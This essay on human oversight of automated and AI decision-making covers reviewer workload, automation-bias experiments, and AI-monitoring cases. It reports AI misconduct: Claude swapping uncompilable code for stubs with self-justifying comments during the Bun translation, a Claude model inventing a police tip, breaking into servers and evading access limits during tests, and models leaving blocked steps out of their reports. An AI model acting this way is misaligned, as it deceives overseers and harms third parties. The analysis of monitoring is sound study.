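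The total is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because only 1,818 of the uses were in service or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected new uses, better reporting and a jump in NASA's numbers.

The list also omits many uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies leave out their national security uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, let agencies leave out individual uses of ordinary commercial software that were not high-impact, as long as they certified that such uses existed. If everyone in an office drafts letters with a chatbot, that use may therefore have no separate entry.

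### Approving, monitoring and sampling

An organization that wants a person in charge of an AI system can choose among three arrangements, or combine them:

1. A person approves each decision before it takes effect.
2. A person monitors many decisions as the system makes them and steps in when something looks wrong.
3. A person reviews a sample afterwards and corrects whatever the sample reveals.

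Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a day. At five minutes per claim, it needs 104 people working eight-hour days. At thirty seconds per claim, it needs only about ten, but nobody can read a file in that time, so their approval would be the empty kind that Manheim and Homewood warn about.

Sampling takes much less work but can be slow to reveal a fault. Suppose reviewers read 100 of each day's 10,000 claims, and a fault spoils one claim in every thousand. The chance that a day's sample contains a spoiled claim is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. On average, a spoiled claim will first appear in the sample after ten or eleven days, when the fault has spoiled about a hundred claims, and the reviewer must still recognize it. A fault that spoils one claim in twenty would almost certainly turn up on the first day. Reviewers sampling Robodebt's debts could have found the averaging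 error in a morning if they had asked for a few payslips.

Monitoring needs fewer people than approval and can stop a bad decision before it takes effect, which sampling can't. But it works only if the person watching notices the problem.

Many public bodies don't have the staff to do any of this continuously. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. In their agencies, separate units for matters such as data protection and security approved a project when it started or changed, and generally stopped supervising it after that. This works for a form that doesn't change after approval, but an agent may take thousands of steps a day, and referring them to another department would be too burdensome. Schmitz and colleagues therefore want departments to supervise the agents they use.

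The same officials said that staff outside the digital units had few of the necessary skills and already had too much work. Six people, all recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated, can't represent German government as a whole. Still, any office that reviews claims at the volumes above would face the same shortage of skills and time.

### Bainbridge on the work left to people

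*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examined what happens to the operators of industrial plants when computers take over most of the control. Bainbridge argued that designers automate partly because they think people are unreliable, but they automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail.

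People are bad at monitoring an automated plant because they can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Taking over by hand gets harder the less often operators do it, because they lose the skill and haven't been following the plant's condition closely enough to know what to do next. They also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which is when they need the most skill.

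Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the operator can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Railroad managers in the 1870s had also feared that safety devices would make men careless. They worried about the men's character, whereas Bainbridge blamed how designers had divided the work.

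Her argument applies to offices only in part, because a benefits claim, unlike an overheating reactor, can usually wait an hour while somebody thinks about it. But a caseworker who has decided thousands of claims can recognize an odd one. If an AI system makes the decisions and the caseworker approves them, she will see mostly correct ones, and her successor may never have decided a claim alone.

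### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested it on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken twenty hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others.

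The trial was small, and real suggestions probably don't contain such errors half the time. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. But many employers now rely on this kind of training as protection, and in the trial it did not keep doctors from following bad advice.

A larger experiment tested whether reviewers correct for discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending recommendations with advice from an AI system. They report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. A person who reviews one application at a time can hardly see a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

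Small differences in the reviewing task also affect how many errors people catch. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to supply the right answer whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones than those who did not. The extra work discouraged them from rejecting suggestions, much as lost time had discouraged railroad engineers from slowing at caution signals. Financial rewards for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

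Some arrangements work well. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that this method caught 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read every image without AI. False alarms did not increase. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

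The trial shows that AI can direct people's attention to the cases that most need it, but it can't show how much the radiologists added, because it had no group in which AI decided alone. Oversight also depends on what the reviewer sees. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who were checking factual claims with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed them the evidence it had found, they trusted it about as much as they should have. When it showed its own verdict and explanation, they relied on it too much.

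Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review will improve average accuracy in fewer tasks as AI gets better.

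An organization can't assume that review makes decisions more accurate. It still needs a reviewer, because somebody must be able to hear appeals and refuse unlawful instructions.

### A program translated in eleven days

Software is probably the field where people have handed the most work to agents, and where a reviewer's limits are easiest to calculate. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took eleven days, or about 49,000 lines a day. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's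 success.

The change added 1,009,272 lines. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful work, would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. To read it all during the eleven-day project, Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute without sleeping. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

He therefore supervised the process and read only part of the code. The work went roughly like this:

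1. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating each pattern in the old code, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448.
2. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code. Two others reviewed it without seeing the writer's reasoning, under instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections. At the peak about 64 copies were running at once.
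3. Sumner read the output of these loops. When he found a problem, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of fixing the code by hand.
4. Claude then worked through the errors reported by the Rust compiler, and after that through every failing test, until all the tests passed on six platforms.

One problem shows why Sumner had to keep reading. When he asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and added long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. He told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours.

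Some tests filled the disk or started thousands of processes, and Sumner writes that these needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide. He had the operating system limit their memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

The tests did most of the checking. Bun's existing tests were written in a third language, so they could run against the new version unchanged. On one platform they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that none had been skipped or deleted, since an agent told to make every test pass could do so by removing the hard ones. The Rust compiler caught other mistakes, because it rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued the old version. About 4 percent of the new code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less.

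The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, a line of code was inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that code in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version that users receive. The feature therefore worked when developers tested it but failed for some users.

In another case, Claude had put in 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. A comment beside the number described it as a stand-in, so an engineer who read that line carefully would probably have caught the error. The tests missed it because none of them was large enough to reach the limit.

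The result was good overall. The new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June with few users noticing. But Sumner had a working original to compare with the new version and tests that the project had built up over years, which most people supervising AI lack. A city that uses AI to decide housing applications has neither. And because the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, they may have shared some of its blind spots, just as two insurance clerks copying from the same faulty paper would make the same mistake.

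### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Late on July 18, 2026, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the murder and had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description.

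Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. It listed some dangerous actions and left the model free to do anything else, whereas the designer of a railroad interlocking allowed only safe moves. Nobody could list every safe action on the open web, but the company could have blocked the model from submitting anything.

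Nobody noticed the false tip for ten weeks. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in their records, where it had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Even if a detective had read the tip, nothing on the form would have shown that a machine wrote it.

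The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on October 9. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the forms were for visas, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. The company described most of this as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

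Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are reasonable grounds, but without the names, outsiders mostly cannot check Anthropic's judgment. The company also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

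Its search for more serious incidents that summer shows how hard that monitoring is. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these cases by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI.

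Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read them. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which would still take one person about 77 years, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Anthropic published this result on September 9, nineteen days before it found the police tip. The tip does not contradict the result, because the company considers it much less serious. But the search could find only what its designers told it to look for, and it relied on the same family of models that it was checking.

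### Reports that leave out the obstacles

An overseer who can't read the full record has to rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

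Suppose a manager asks an agent to total a year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. Stopping to report the gap would delay her by a few minutes, but if the agent totals the other eleven months without mentioning March, she gets a wrong figure that looks right. She could catch the mistake by counting the months, but only if she suspected a problem. Monitoring may detect an improper action from the trace it leaves, but finding an omission requires comparing the report with the full log.

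The Erie's conductors also explained their own delays, but telegraph operators separately recorded when the trains arrived. Companies could get a similar check on agents by having ordinary software list every failed step and attach the list to the agent's summary. The manager would then see a failed attempt to open the March file even if the agent left it out.

### What overseers must now do

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For some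 systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits would have to comply from December 2, 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

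The experiments suggest that parts of Article 14 will be much easier to satisfy than others. A company can add a stop button and test that it works. It can also train reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan had such training and still followed the planted errors. A company could test its reviewers better by occasionally putting known mistakes into their work and counting how many they catch.

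An April 2025 memorandum from OMB sets duties for American agencies that use AI in high-impact ways. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from the agencies' own entries, lists the main ones: an agency must test the system, assess its effects on people's rights, have it reviewed independently, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. For each of these safeguards, about seven in ten agencies gave no information. They may have the safeguards and have left the fields blank, but an outsider can't tell. As Caputo points out, agencies are also adding these systems while the government cuts its expert staff, leaving fewer people who could judge whether the systems work.

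The newest American commitments for companies that build the most advanced models are voluntary. The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what to measure. The auditors' usefulness will also depend on whether they can choose which logs to read, because managers can otherwise prepare the evidence themselves, as Equity Funding's managers did when its auditors asked for it.

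None of these duties determines who answers for harm done by an AI system. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility disappears between a machine and an organization. They argue that these gaps result from how people design the system and the office around it, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They want organizations to keep clear lines of human accountability and make sure the people who work with a system can verify that it works. They would also keep AI out of places where it would weaken a public body's legitimacy or long-term stability.

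The second requirement is the hardest to meet at the scale of Bun or of Anthropic's transcripts. Schmitz and Bryson also worry that a single system would replace the varied judgment of many officials. When caseworkers differ, one of them may report a bad rule or refuse to apply it, and a system that treats every case alike removes that chance.

Computer scientists have tried a different way of keeping a person responsible. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors and reviewers use AI for its 2027 edition but requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference also limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public under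 the authors' names.

The video is a stronger test than the railroads' repeat-back, since an author has to explain an argument, not just repeat it. It does not show that the proof is correct, because a person can explain a mistaken proof clearly and sincerely. It also takes reviewers' time, which is already short. In November 2026 the conference's public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in earlier years.

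## How far the earlier record applies to AI

From the Erie's rulebook to Robodebt, organizations automated control mostly with rules people had written. Large language models work differently, and scholars who draw on much the same history disagree about how far it applies to these models.

### Slow adoption and human control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of new methods from the much slower work of building products and reorganizing workplaces around them. Electric motors brought factories little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor saw early signs of a similar lag with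 AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI adoption will be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Its example is a tool from the software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is known too late for a warning to be useful.

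Narayanan and Kapoor prefer regular audits, live monitoring, strict limits on what a system can reach, and automatic cut-offs when it crosses a threshold to having a person approve every decision. They think requiring approval each time either turns the reviewer into a "rubber stamp" or loses business to a less careful competitor. They predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs, and that companies will want this mostly because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

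Some organizations have adopted AI quickly. By September 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor had thought AI's effect on real software engineering was modest. But software is unusually easy to test and Anthropic is an AI company, so this is weak evidence about adoption in hospitals or courts.

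A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, makes the more basic objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, this would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The telegraph supports this point. American railroads took decades to adopt it for running trains, yet it moved decisions from the conductor to the dispatcher.

The argument from profit is also weak when someone else bears the losses from errors. Western Union risked only the price of a telegram, and Michigan's unemployment agency collected penalties from people it had wrongly accused. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies neglect safety when others suffer the harm. They want regulators to make the companies pay, but in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands the government itself made the errors.

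### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expect gradual change but think people could lose control through it. They describe two ways institutions come to serve people. People can steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that wants a productive economy has a reason to build schools, and a state that relies on its army can't treat its soldiers' families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than voting, and that people underrate it because institutions have always needed them.

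Governments that live on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Any government could end up in a similar position if most tax came from AI companies and AI did most of the work of police and officials. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. No one would have to plan any of this, because companies and countries that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that didn't.

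The Erie's engineers could strike effectively in the 1850s because few other men could do their job, and the directors probably learned things from the strikes that were missing from the reports. When the railroads turned to the telephone after 1907, the telegraphers lost some of their leverage, but the railroads still needed other workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear a broader loss of leverage, because AI could replace nearly all kinds of mental work and leave people no other job from which to bargain.

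The record also shows that a government's need for human staff gave some people little protection. In 1942 the American government needed the help of the Census Bureau's staff, who gave it willingly, but it did not need the consent of the Japanese Americans it removed from their homes. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have done terrible things while they depended on people. They claim only that this dependence set a limit, because a state that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed. No state has existed without human officials, so nobody can test the claim against one.

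*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which AI replaces large numbers of officials, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far. It is harder to show that governments would allow so many replacements, because a legislature could refuse each one.

### AI among markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies rather than treating AI as a new kind of mind. All of these reduce more information than anyone could handle to a summary that people can use. A buyer who knows the price of wheat doesn't need to know about the harvest. Such summaries always leave things out. Before 2008, for example, central banks managed the economy through a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing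 market. On this view, a language model summarizes an enormous amount of human writing in a form that people can question and rearrange. Beniger had described office forms in much the same way.

Farrell and colleagues draw a political lesson from this. After printing and markets had caused harm, people had to campaign for libel law, deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and keep revising them. The Massachusetts railroad board fits this account, since merchants and manufacturers had pressed for it before the Revere collision.

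Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) uses the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago as one of its examples. Standard grades let buyers order wheat without seeing it. They also let the owners of grain elevators buy poor wheat cheaply, mix in just enough good wheat and sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble with AI, which may disadvantage some people in ways that are even harder to put into words because engineers often can't say what a model ignores.

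Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give leaders the control they hope for. China's central officials have judged provincial officials by local economic growth, so provincial officials learned to adjust the figures. If central officials turn to AI-written assessments, their subordinates will learn to write documents that impress the AI. Farrell and Shalizi call their forecast a hesitant bet.

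Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogs were. The comparison fits a model that summarizes files better than it fits an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder, which a card catalog cannot do. Whether or not the model has intentions, Anthropic had to limit what it could do as well as judge what it wrote.

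Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* draws a different lesson from the nineteenth century, that governments should regulate a technology's effects but not the technology itself. It says that Americans never regulated railroad tracks and switches, only effects such as rates and worker safety. This is wrong. In 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train control, and British inspectors had long insisted on interlocking before a new line could open. If regulators had dealt only with effects, they would have had to wait for collisions before acting. Brookings is more convincing when it argues that AI differs from railroads because one commission could learn the railroad business, while AI is entering the work of every department at once.

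### Caputo's dossier, trigger and audit

Caputo proposes using AI to do some of the oversight. His history of railroad regulation describes a trap in which government becomes harder to understand as it becomes more capable. He thinks AI could lessen this problem by making complicated decisions easier to examine. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its limit on fine soot, handling 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation. A congressional aide could ask an AI assistant which assumptions the agency's conclusion rested on and how different assumptions would change it.

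Agencies will also use AI to make decisions, and Caputo would adapt the law to this in three ways. One is a "Model and System Dossier", a file that an agency would have to keep on each AI system it relies on. For a system that assesses disability claims, it would record:

- what the system decides, and how often a person reviews its output
- where its data came from and what is missing from them
- its error rates, including those for different groups of claimants
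- how testers tried to make it fail, and which faults the agency left in place
- how the agency will notice if its performance gets worse
- what anyone can reconstruct about a single decision
- every change to the system, and the reason for it
- which official is responsible for it
- what the supplier refuses to disclose

The file would become part of the official record, so a claimant could challenge a decision by showing that the file was inadequate.

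Caputo's second proposal covers updates to the model. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a day, and approvals fall from 60 percent to 55 after it installs a new version. The agency now refuses 500 more claims a day under the same written rules, and Caputo argues that it has in effect changed its rule. He would require the agency to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain the effects it expected if an update significantly altered the results, the factors behind them or their effect on particular groups. If the update amounted to a new rule, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for making one.

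His last proposal, "deference to audit", concerns the courts. If an agency had tested and monitored its system and an independent auditor had confirmed this, judges would presume that the technical part of its decisions was reasonable. Agencies that skipped these steps would face more skeptical judges. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not by arguing that AI in general can't be trusted.

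This resembles the English presumption that computers work correctly, which made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. In both cases the person harmed has to find the fault. But Seema Misra's lawyers could not get the Horizon data they asked for, whereas a claimant's lawyer could read the dossier's list of known failures. The safeguard would therefore depend on agencies and suppliers writing down what they know. Fujitsu and the Post Office did not tell the courts what they knew about Horizon's faults. Caputo would let judges and a claimant's experts see trade secrets in confidence. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

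The auditors would have to be independent as well. Caputo wants audit units inside each agency, outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and a central office for the most important systems. Outside auditors have the better record. When GAO rechecked Social Security's reviews of its own payments in the 1970s, it found errors that the agency's reviewers had missed.

He says his plan works only if the effort of checking grows more slowly than the complexity of what is checked. Otherwise, the dossier just adds paperwork. The translation of Bun met that condition because the project already had tests that could make more than a million checks. A disability office has no such tests, and somebody would have to build them from cases whose right answers are known.

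### Rules that nobody wrote

Russell Ackoff found the fault in an inventory program in a day, using graph paper, because the program followed a fixed rule. Robodebt's critics could likewise repeat its division of annual income by 26. A language model contains no such rule to check. Its behavior comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and researchers can only partly say what these represent. Farrell and Shalizi add that developers train such models to do well on average, which makes them less accurate in rare cases, and that a model may not indicate when a case is unusual. Someone with three part-time jobs and an income that changes every week is therefore at more risk of an error than a typical claimant.

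In this respect AI is harder to oversee than older programs, but even programs with readable rules were not always corrected quickly. Anyone could have understood Robodebt's averaging from a short description, yet it lasted more than four years.

An auditor can also test a model by taking a refused claim, changing only the applicant's nationality, and submitting both versions a thousand times. This would not work on a caseworker, who would soon notice the repetition. Such tests could have shown Dutch officials how much weight their risk model gave to citizenship. They require access to the system and an auditor who thinks of the right thing to vary, so they help an agency's own staff and outside auditors far more than the person whose claim was refused.

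### Clerks who could refuse or report

Isaac Lewis refused to drive his train past Turner, Sandra Palmen wrote a memo about the 300 Dutch families, and Ronald Secrist exposed Equity Funding. Automation leaves fewer people in a position to do such things. Some supporters of AI see this as an advantage. Dean Ball, who later drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in 2025 that executives would say "jump" and thousands or millions of agents would ask "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi, who quote him, reply that orders often need adjusting, and that an official who meets an unusual case may understand it better than the person who gave the order. They cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who found that officials use an unfamiliar case to rethink what a policy means, while a program applies the categories it already has.

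Clerks did not always prevent harm. Census staff volunteered their tables in 1942, and Michigan's decisions were wrong 44 percent of the time even when staff took part. Most people in these episodes did as they were told, but outsiders often learned of the worst abuses from the few who didn't. Equity Funding's computer let a small group do work that would once have needed many forgers, and a similar fraud with AI agents might have even fewer witnesses.

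Developers can train a model to refuse some requests, and it would then refuse them in every office that used it. That could be more dependable than relying on a clerk to be brave enough to refuse. But the developer decides in advance what the model should refuse, and no clerk in Michigan would have recognized the state's fraud program as wrong from a list of forbidden acts.

### Asking a model for its reasons

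Unlike a punched-card tabulator, which could not justify its totals, a language model can give a manager a clear written explanation of why it recommended refusing a claim. That explanation may be false. Caputo warns that a model can cite factors that did not determine the result, or evidence that isn't in the file.

He also points out that people do something similar. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't say accurately what influenced their own judgments. A caseworker who writes "insufficient medical evidence" may sincerely be wrong about why she refused. But she writes a limited number of explanations and can lose her job over a dishonest one. A model can produce a persuasive paragraph for every refusal, including the mistaken ones. When Jarred Sumner's copies of Claude avoided a problem in the code, they wrote long comments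 explaining why this was acceptable.

Asking a model about a decision is useful when the answer can be checked. If the answer is that a March 3 medical report shows the claimant can work, a reviewer can read the report. Caputo recommends this kind of checking, and Jain and colleagues' experiment on fact-checkers supports his recommendation. He also hopes that researchers will eventually be able to examine a model's reasoning directly by studying its internal activity, which nobody can do with a caseworker. He describes this as speculative.

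### AI that checks AI

Earlier checks also relied on machines, such as the collator that matched Social Security cards, but people designed each machine to make one comparison and knew what it was. An AI checker can read an entire file and flag anything in it. It also costs little enough to run on every case, more than any human staff could read. Caputo argues that the realistic alternative to AI review is often no review.

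How much a second AI system helps in checking the first depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and a second system catches nine out of ten errors. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, about 10 wrong decisions remain. But if 40 of the 100 errors come from a misreading of the law that both systems share, the checker misses all 40 and about 6 of the other 60, so about 46 remain. Someone reading the checker's report could not tell the two cases apart, because it lists only the errors the checker found.

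AI searched far more of Anthropic's transcripts than people could have read, but its first search missed a break-in that staff later came across. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable systems to watch more capable ones, which should at least reduce shared mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people reviewing an AI-run government would need still more AI to understand it. Planting known errors would test an AI checker as it would a human reviewer, provided that people independent of the checker's developer choose the errors, not the model itself.

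### The dispute of November 2026

That November, the leaders of AI companies argued publicly over how much AI should decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, described a debate over whether humans should step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It reported that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. The Straits Times reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI against a loss of "agency and control".

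Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security was worth giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, 2026). The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

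All of these men sell AI that makes decisions for its users, and none of them publicly defended letting it govern people. Castro observes that Amodei was separating the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of the work and decision-making that people do now. Few people would object to that distinction in principle, but it is hard to maintain in an office. Australian officials never proposed that a program should govern anyone, but once they stopped asking employers for pay records, the program determined who had to prove that they owed nothing.
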